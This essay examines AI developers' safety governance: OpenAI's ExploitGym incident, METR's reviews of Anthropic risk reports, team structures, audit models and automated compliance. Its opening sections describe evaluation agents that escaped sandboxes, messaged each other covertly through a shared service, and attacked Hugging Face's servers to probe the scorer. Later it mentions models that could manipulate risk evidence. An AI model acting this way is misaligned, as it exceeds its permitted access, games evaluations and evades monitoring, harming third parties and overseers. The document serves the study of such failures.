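The Hugging Face break-in began with ExploitGym, a dangerous-capability evaluation of 898 tasks. In each task, a model has to attack software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) without internet access.

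Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw did not allow the attack. Agents stuck on them found they could leave messages for one another in a shared service for installing software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

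METR's account is independent but limited. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and said the agents were often unreliable. METR also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its wording, though it stands by its conclusions. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's earlier incidents or the company's own response, so most of the evidence about missed warnings comes from OpenAI.

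OpenAI had described part of this danger in its 2025 framework. A model with strong cyber skills and the ability to work alone for long periods, it warned, might bypass sandboxes and monitors, and "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". OpenAI also required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a High model. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and the unreleased research model that drove most of the attack was comparable to Sol in scale. But the framework doesn't specify whether running tens of thousands of agents in a test counts as large-scale use.

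The framework apparently focuses more on testing as the way to find danger than as a source of it. Good elicitation increases the danger from testing because it removes restraints on the model. OpenAI ran ExploitGym with weaker safeguards than its customers' models have, to find out what its models could do. It later found that a model's tendency to attack the surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Critics are right that hurried elicitation underestimates a model's capabilities, but more thorough elicitation also needs a stronger sandbox.

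METR, an outside group, had also identified this kind of danger before July, though it did not predict an attack on another company. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, summarises a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents operating without people's knowledge.

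OpenAI's internal warnings were more specific. The table combines the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with details from The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

| 2026 | Sign of trouble | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reached the internet and left messages for one another | An internal team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp what the messages meant |
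| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents using a message board to move around the network | On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded the shared software service and caused an outage | Security staff blocked one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and testing resumed |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the runs and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

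Between the dates in the last two rows, OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible.

Staff saw the behaviour about six weeks before the attack, so this wasn't simply a case of researchers being too busy with paperwork to imagine a new danger. Some of them lacked the authority to stop the work or didn't realise they should use it. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Most of these rules are procedural, and a good compliance office might have insisted on them earlier.

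Security and the science of alignment also failed. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the shared service. During training, OpenAI had sometimes rewarded agents for probing the systems around them, which may have taught the model to do it again. CyberScoop, a security news site, reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

The critics' best evidence is that OpenAI did not monitor these evaluations with software it already had, which read agents' chains of thought for signs of misconduct. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal use and major training runs, which it considered riskiest. It estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Someone with time to ask what could go wrong during a test might have noticed the gap, but OpenAI could also have closed it with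 a simple rule. It now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Better upkeep might have removed the broken ones. But testers want some tasks that no current model can solve, because a test that every model passes is useless, and it is hard to tell an impossible task from a very difficult one.

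After the attack, OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment, so a slowdown did free people for safety work, though much of that work was repair. Staff also built a new test based on the incident, surrounding ExploitGym's hardest tasks with decoy systems that a model could attack instead of doing its job. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56 percent of trials, and Astra never did. OpenAI published these results on 1 September, six weeks after connecting its agents to the break-in. Evidently, the assessors could quickly develop a test for unexpected behavior once the company treated it as urgent.

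### Do the reports support their conclusions?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who has tracked AI companies' safety practices, argued in 2025 that their evaluation reports mostly don't support their conclusions. If that is right, a team can run every required test and still not know whether a model is safe. Anthropic's work on automated AI research is a useful example because METR has reviewed several versions of it. METR began such reviews with a pilot in 2025, in which it saw unredacted evidence and a draft critique by Anthropic's internal sceptics.

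In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from AI that automates research as low, based on internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs that progress was speeding up, and a survey of how employees used its models. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this rating.

METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are bad at answering such questions accurately. Sample size alone can matter a lot. Suppose a company asks 20 randomly chosen employees whether AI has doubled their output, and none says yes. At the 95 percent confidence level, that result is compatible with up to about 14 percent of all staff saying yes, and they might include the people whose work matters most.

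METR's other objection was to the logic. Anthropic's argument neglected the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it. A simple calculation shows how. If AI takes over a share *s* of the time each project needs and does that part almost instantly, the work goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s*).

When models do half of the work, research goes twice as fast, even if no model could replace a researcher. Evidence that models can't replace researchers therefore doesn't rule out a dangerous acceleration.

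These faults were not universal. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though METR wanted more analysis in places. METR's criticism of the February report concerned one argument.

By August, Anthropic had dealt with much of the logical problem by asking directly whether progress was twice as fast as before AI accelerated it. Anthropic judged that it was not but, SiliconANGLE reports, said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Models had reached the top of its best tests of individual research tasks, so the tests could no longer measure how much room for improvement remained.

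However, the public report had a new weakness. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the private version that METR read. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

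In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. Anthropic's assessors had evidently considered the issue, since the private version of the report includes their doubts. The public version omits them, which more research time would not have fixed, and the record doesn't show who removed them or why.

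On the same day, METR published its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment, examining data on performance, computing power and staffing, reading employee surveys and interviewing about 15 people. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change.

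Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks were analysed, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply well to messier work.

METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If progress has gone from one unit a year to two, AI would account for about 0.8 of the extra unit, so AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. Whether Anthropic had reached a doubling could therefore depend on whether it counted all of the acceleration or only AI's share. A threshold that sounds precise can still require a lot of judgment to apply, and better science would help with that more than another checklist.

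Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", a sensible worry when the subject is how to do research faster. Five days later, Anthropic declared in its securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. That brought its public position closer to METR's, but Anthropic did not concede that the August report was wrong about the models of the time.

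With the 2026 reports, Anthropic improved its argument, stated its doubts more openly and let qualified outsiders check the private evidence. This fixed part of the problem, but a reader of the public version still can't follow the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion and has to trust METR instead.

### An eleven-month gap

The August report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, a failure that had little to do with science. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's cybersecurity content, explains that Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering the gap. The classifiers were the main achievement of the old safety policy, and the earlier rating had relied on protection that was less complete than Anthropic's staff believed.

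In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that he was sceptical of the reports at first, but thought better of them because of disclosures like this, in which Anthropic revealed alarming information it didn't have to share. His point about candour is fair, and a regular report at least gives staff a chance to correct an earlier rating in public.

But Anthropic didn't need a new threat model to find the gap. It already knew about the danger, had built the defence and had promised to maintain it. Somebody needed to check regularly that the classifiers covered everything they were supposed to cover. That is routine compliance work, and Anthropic seems to have done too little of it in this case.

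## Does separating compliance from research help?

A company can try to protect both compliance and research by giving them to different people. Staff who only checked safeguards might have noticed Anthropic's eleven-month gap sooner, and researchers with no launch duties could keep looking for new dangers during a busy month. But someone who checks a biology test has to understand biology, and such people are scarce. OpenAI has reorganised this work several times since 2023, so it is the best case for comparing the arrangements.

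### How OpenAI has organised the work

OpenAI began with one Preparedness team that did the research, ran the tests and reported to the Safety Advisory Group. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that in July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Madry, to work on AI reasoning without announcing it publicly. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, while Tejal Patwardhan managed the team day to day. The change alarmed a former senior employee, who said that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

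By April 2025 Candela had also left the post, to become what he called an intern on a healthcare project. A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had recently put all governance under the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at the company for five years. The group's leaders would serve one-year terms. Several teams now shared the preparedness work, including evaluations and safeguards. This partly separated compliance from research, since the teams studied the models and Agarwal's group judged from the results which safeguards were needed.

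OpenAI then seems to have gone about ten months without a head of preparedness, until it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. In July it moved safety closer to research. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain would temporarily replace Johannes Heidecke, the departing head of safety systems. OpenAI had now put its safety organisation under a research leader twice in less than two years.

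The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of that month and gave its responsibilities to senior staff in existing teams. Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. OpenAI told TNW that it had not disbanded the team and that it had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain.

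In both accounts, different senior people are responsible for different dangers, and the work continues. The accounts differ on whether these people still form a team, but OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that several teams shared the work. That difference therefore matters less than who combines the evidence when a danger comes from several abilities at once. Formally, that would be Jain or the Safety Advisory Group, but OpenAI hasn't explained how this works in practice.

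### Should assessors work inside research teams?

A biologist who sits with the people training a model may hear about a jump in its abilities weeks before launch, and can test an early version and ask for changes while they are still easy to make. TNW adds that a central team can become a place where colleagues file warnings that nobody acts on, and that many security organisations have moved their specialists into engineering teams for this reason.

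OpenAI's record gives this argument some support. During the months when it apparently had no head of preparedness, it launched four flagship models and published its study of how an attacker might retrain gpt-oss. The study drew on both launch staff and researchers from elsewhere in the company. The lack of a single leader evidently didn't stop either launch work or research, though nobody can say how much more research a unified team would have done.

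The main objection is that a manager whose group is about to release a model has reasons to prefer a reassuring result, and an assessor inside that group may depend on that manager for promotion. Responsibility also becomes harder to trace. If a central team clears a dangerous model, the board and regulators know whom to question, but according to TNW, OpenAI has not named the senior staff who now make these judgements.

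Specialists can also miss dangers that span several fields. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could hack, worked for long periods without supervision and ignored the limits of their task. A cyber expert, an alignment researcher and a security engineer could each have examined part of that problem competently and still have missed how serious it was.

The choice therefore depends on how many dangers the assessors notice and how often the company acts on what they say. Suppose embedded assessors notice 80 percent of serious dangers but get action on only half of them, while a separate team notices 50 percent and gets action on 80 percent of those. In both cases the company deals with 40 percent of the dangers. Nobody has measured either quantity at an AI developer, so people can reasonably disagree about which arrangement is better.

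Events in 2026 don't show whether separation helps. OpenAI slowed Astra about a week after it reportedly disbanded its central team, and cancelled Astra's successor the following month, so its assessors could still affect a launch under the new arrangement. But staff had presumably developed many of the tests and rules under the old one. The central team's record is also unclear. OpenAI tested GPT-4o in a single week while the team existed, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before the team was reportedly disbanded.

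### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often try to combine expertise with independence by dividing risk management among three groups, called lines. The first line runs the business and is responsible for the risks it creates. The second line consists of risk and compliance specialists, who set rules and challenge the first line's decisions. The third line consists of internal auditors, who examine the work of the other two and report to the board of directors, so executives can't easily suppress their findings.

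Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, suggested how AI companies could adopt this model in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2022). A year later, in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, Schuett argued that auditors could find risk practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the danger, and receive complaints from whistleblowers. Schuett also acknowledged that auditors slow a company down, that executives can capture them, and that they are useful only if they can recognise bad practices.

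Under this model, a central assessment team at an AI developer belongs to the second line, because it checks AI models that other people build. An assessor inside a research team is closer to the first line. When OpenAI spread out its assessors, the Safety Advisory Group's independent check became more important, but that group consists of OpenAI staff and cannot block a release. Obsolete noted in 2025 that OpenAI had not identified the group's members in its revised framework.

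| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Staff under separate leaders for each danger | Subject experts, who also draft the risk report |
| Who checks the testing? | The Safety Advisory Group | Colleagues who look for weaknesses, then the Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive |
| Who audits both? | A board committee oversees the process | Staff review the policy's implementation, and an outside reviewer checks procedure about once a year |

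Neither company seems to have publicly described a safety audit team of the kind Schuett proposed. Anthropic comes closer, but it gives one person several jobs that Schuett's proposal would separate. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, approves decisions about models and receives reports of possible violations. The company reduces the resulting conflict of interest by letting staff report to an executive who doesn't work under the officer, or to a board member if the complaint concerns the officer. It also shows the unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees, any of whom can object if the public version omits too much.

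Anthropic says the yearly outside check will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that staff ran a biology test on time without asking whether the test would detect a dangerous model. An auditor with technical knowledge and a broader mandate could ask that, and could also check whether the classifiers scan every conversation they should. The eleven-month gap is probably the best example of a failure that an internal auditor would have caught.

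Extra checks help only if the reviewers use different evidence. If three reviewers each independently miss a fifth of serious errors, all three will miss only 0.8 percent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if they all rely on the same flawed test, they may miss the same errors, and the company will then miss close to 20 percent. This is a risk at AI developers, where the assessors usually supply the evidence that everyone else reviews.

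Banking gives another reason for caution. A British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the three lines had given banks false confidence. It found that responsibilities were blurred and that staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the standing to challenge colleagues who brought in revenue. Schuett's proposal is sensible, and internal audit is common in other industries, but the case for it at AI developers still rests on analogy.

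### A separate framework for legal duties

Anthropic has separated compliance from its other safety work more clearly in its documents than in its staffing. On 19 December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's SB 53 and other legal requirements. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish a plan for complying with the California law. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and set out what the company considers best practice, even where that differed from the law.

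Keeping its voluntary policy separate from its legal compliance plan lets Anthropic revise the policy as the science changes without rewriting a legal document each time. It changed the policy four times between April and July 2026, adjusting its definitions of the thresholds for automated research and for new biological weapons. If the policy had also been the compliance plan, Anthropic's lawyers would have had to consider the consequences of every adjustment.

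But the legal compliance framework covers some dangers that Anthropic's voluntary best-practice policy leaves out. As Anthropic described it in December 2025, the framework includes cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological threats, which the company dropped from the voluntary policy two months later. Somebody at Anthropic presumably still has to assess these threats.

It is unclear whether different people administer the two documents. The voluntary policy puts the Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of implementing it, but neither that policy nor the announcement of the compliance framework names anyone responsible for the legal duties. Anthropic had separate compliance staff as early as 2024, so lawyers or compliance specialists may well do the filing. But both documents depend on knowing what the models can do, and the same experts probably supply most of that knowledge. If so, the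 separation would save them some editing, but they would still have to run most of the tests.

Two sets of rules can also confuse the people who have to follow them. AIWI, a group that works on whistleblowing at AI companies, found it "a bit confusing" how Anthropic's policy for reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy related to the company's policies on other violations. OpenAI may face a similar problem, since *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) lists a Frontier Governance Framework alongside the company's Preparedness Framework.

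### Can outsiders take some of the work?

Outside organisations can take over research more easily than launch work. The best example is the large laboratory trial of biology novices. No developer had to spare a team of biologists for a year, and the trial was possible because it didn't have to finish before a particular release.

Pre-launch tests are harder to outsource. The developer has to give outside testers a near-final model, and by then little time may remain, as METR found with o3 and Apollo Research with Astra. The developer usually runs its own tests as well, so the outside tests add evidence but don't save it much work.

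Outsiders can also review the developer's reasoning. METR found an important flaw in Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research, and Anthropic largely dealt with it in its next report. This is good evidence that outside review can improve an assessment, but not that it saves time. Review probably takes up some staff time, since METR interviewed staff for its later study of Anthropic's research speed, and Anthropic expects its staff to spend time answering reviewers' questions.

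Under Anthropic's policy, the review also comes late. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report before it goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. External reviewers receive it within a week of that, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The comments may embarrass the company or improve its next report, but will often come too late to affect the decision under review. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier. It also bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company, and wants to avoid organisations whose success depends entirely on working with AI developers. These rules make reviewers more independent but further reduce the number of people who could do the job.

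### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside review works only if someone inside the company can share sensitive information. In early October 2026, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the company's investigation. Wang was a program manager who had helped lead work on safety cases.

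OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It also told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not disclose the specific violations or connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack.

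The researchers gave their account in posts and in an open letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking information to the press. Their individual cases differ:

| Person | Sensitive information | The researcher's account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Communications with METR | The company said orally that the way Korbak communicated with METR was the reason; talking to METR was part of the job |
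| Balesni | Material for talks with other companies about keeping AI reasoning possible to monitor | Balesni checked with managers, removed sensitive details first and believed that senior leaders supported the work |
| Wang | An executive's email account | OpenAI gave Wang access for recruiting and failed to remove it on request; Wang opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

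Wang's case, as described, has little to do with research exchange. The other two cases involve a conflict that exists even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. A company has to protect details that could help an attacker or a competitor. But METR can't find the errors in an investigation without seeing non-public evidence, and companies can't agree on limits to a risky technique without discussing it.

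Korbak and colleagues wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time", but OpenAI said the policies were clear. Both statements could be partly true if the company had a clear general rule about sensitive information but no settled way to apply it to an investigator it had invited in. The public evidence isn't enough to confirm this.

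The researchers also said the abrupt dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The researchers feared OpenAI would use the case to justify restricting METR's access, and urged the company to keep a promise that its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. These are fears from people with a grievance, but employees who don't know which conversations could get them dismissed have an obvious reason to talk less.

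Among other things, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for more procedure, in the form of clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups. A good compliance office could provide these by listing what an approved evaluator may see, naming someone who can clear unusual requests, and requiring an answer within a day or two. Researchers would then spend less time guessing what is allowed. But if the office took three weeks to clear each document, it would prevent much of the exchange it was supposed to make safe.

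### Automated compliance

Software might reduce the compliance workload without a reorganisation. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, predict that AI systems will do many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision. They list automated evaluations, attacks on a model to find its weaknesses, transparency reports, staff training and letters to regulators. The two generally disagree about how strictly governments should regulate AI, but both think automation would make that choice less painful.

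They expect some costs to remain. AI agents that work only on computers can't guard a data centre. Some tests need people to interact with a model and notice unfamiliar risks. If a law required a company to wait six months before distributing a model's weights, software couldn't shorten the wait.

The tasks that remain after automation often occupy the scarcest specialists. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that the average firm spends 1.34 percent of its labour costs on tasks related to regulation. In a company of 5,000 people on equal pay, that would be 67 full-time jobs, which the company could easily afford. But if ten virologists had to supply the evidence for many of those tasks, automating the forms would save them little time. Automation will free time for threat research only if it takes over work that threat researchers now do.

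Some evidence already suggests that separating compliance from research can help. Anthropic's automated search for jailbreaks was far faster than its outside bounty hunters, and OpenAI relies on automated evaluations to keep up with its launches. But neither company has shown that its specialists spent the time they saved on new dangers.

O'Keefe and Frazier also propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that would keep a law from taking effect until software could do most of the compliance work. In their example, the law would restrict exports of models that greatly help untrained people make a pathogen. It would take effect a month after the US commerce secretary found a tool that could identify such models for at most $10,000 each. The tool would be allowed to miss at most 1 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flag at most 1 percent of safe ones. These figures are illustrative,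 but a trigger like this would be hard to meet.

To be 95 percent confident that a tool misses fewer than 1 percent of dangerous models, a regulator would have to watch it identify about 300 of them without a mistake. The reason is that a tool with a miss rate of exactly 1 percent would pass *n* such tests in a row with probability

0.99ⁿ,

which falls below 5 percent only when *n* reaches 299. Nobody has 300 independently developed models of this kind. Researchers could retrain a few models to produce many dangerous versions, but a tool that recognised those might still miss a new design. The price is a problem too. The laboratory trial of novices cost $1.9 million, so a $10,000 tool would have to predict what people could do in a laboratory from tests on a computer, which seem to overstate how much models help.

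O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that designing a trigger would be difficult and that dangerous abilities might arrive before the software to test for them, leaving the law inactive when it was most needed. They also warn that a malicious developer could use an automated test for dangerous biology to train a model, rewarding it for higher scores.

O'Keefe and Frazier also propose more lenient treatment, perhaps fewer inspections, for companies that properly use approved software. This would encourage companies to adopt good tools, but it would also give them a reason to focus on passing the software's checks instead of looking for dangers it can't detect. That would be compliance drift, even though no staff caused it. Their proposal excludes any company that manipulates the software or gives it misleading information, but a company could neglect unlisted dangers without doing either.

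A further problem arises when the software is itself an advanced AI model. Anthropic warns that once models can automate research, they may do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and may also be able to manipulate the evidence, and it recommends very high standards of proof in that case. Anthropic said in its securities filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research because of what it expected from future models, so the warning may soon apply to its own work. Someone independent of the model must check at least part of its output, and that person also needs time and expertise.

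### Which arrangements have evidence behind them?

| Arrangement | Evidence from AI developers | What remains an argument |
|---|---|---|
| One central team | OpenAI's team produced original research, including MLE-bench | Its members have more power to object |
| Assessors in research teams | OpenAI still delayed Astra and cancelled its successor | They notice dangers earlier and get them fixed faster |
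| Internal audit of safety work | None found in public | It would catch neglected safeguards |
| Separate legal framework | Anthropic has changed its voluntary policy often since publishing one | Researchers spend less time on legal duties |
| Outside review | METR's criticism preceded a better argument from Anthropic | It reduces the work inside the company |
| Automated compliance | Some safety tests take far less time | Specialists use the saved time for threat research |

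Outside review has the strongest support, because METR published its objections and readers can check Anthropic's next report against them. Internal audit may be just as useful, but outsiders can't tell until a developer tries it and discloses some of the results.

OpenAI's experience is hard to interpret partly because none of its arrangements lasted long. Its three heads of preparedness served for about nine, eight and five months. The laboratory trial of novices took more than a year to set up and run, so none of the three held the job long enough to oversee a study like that from start to finish.
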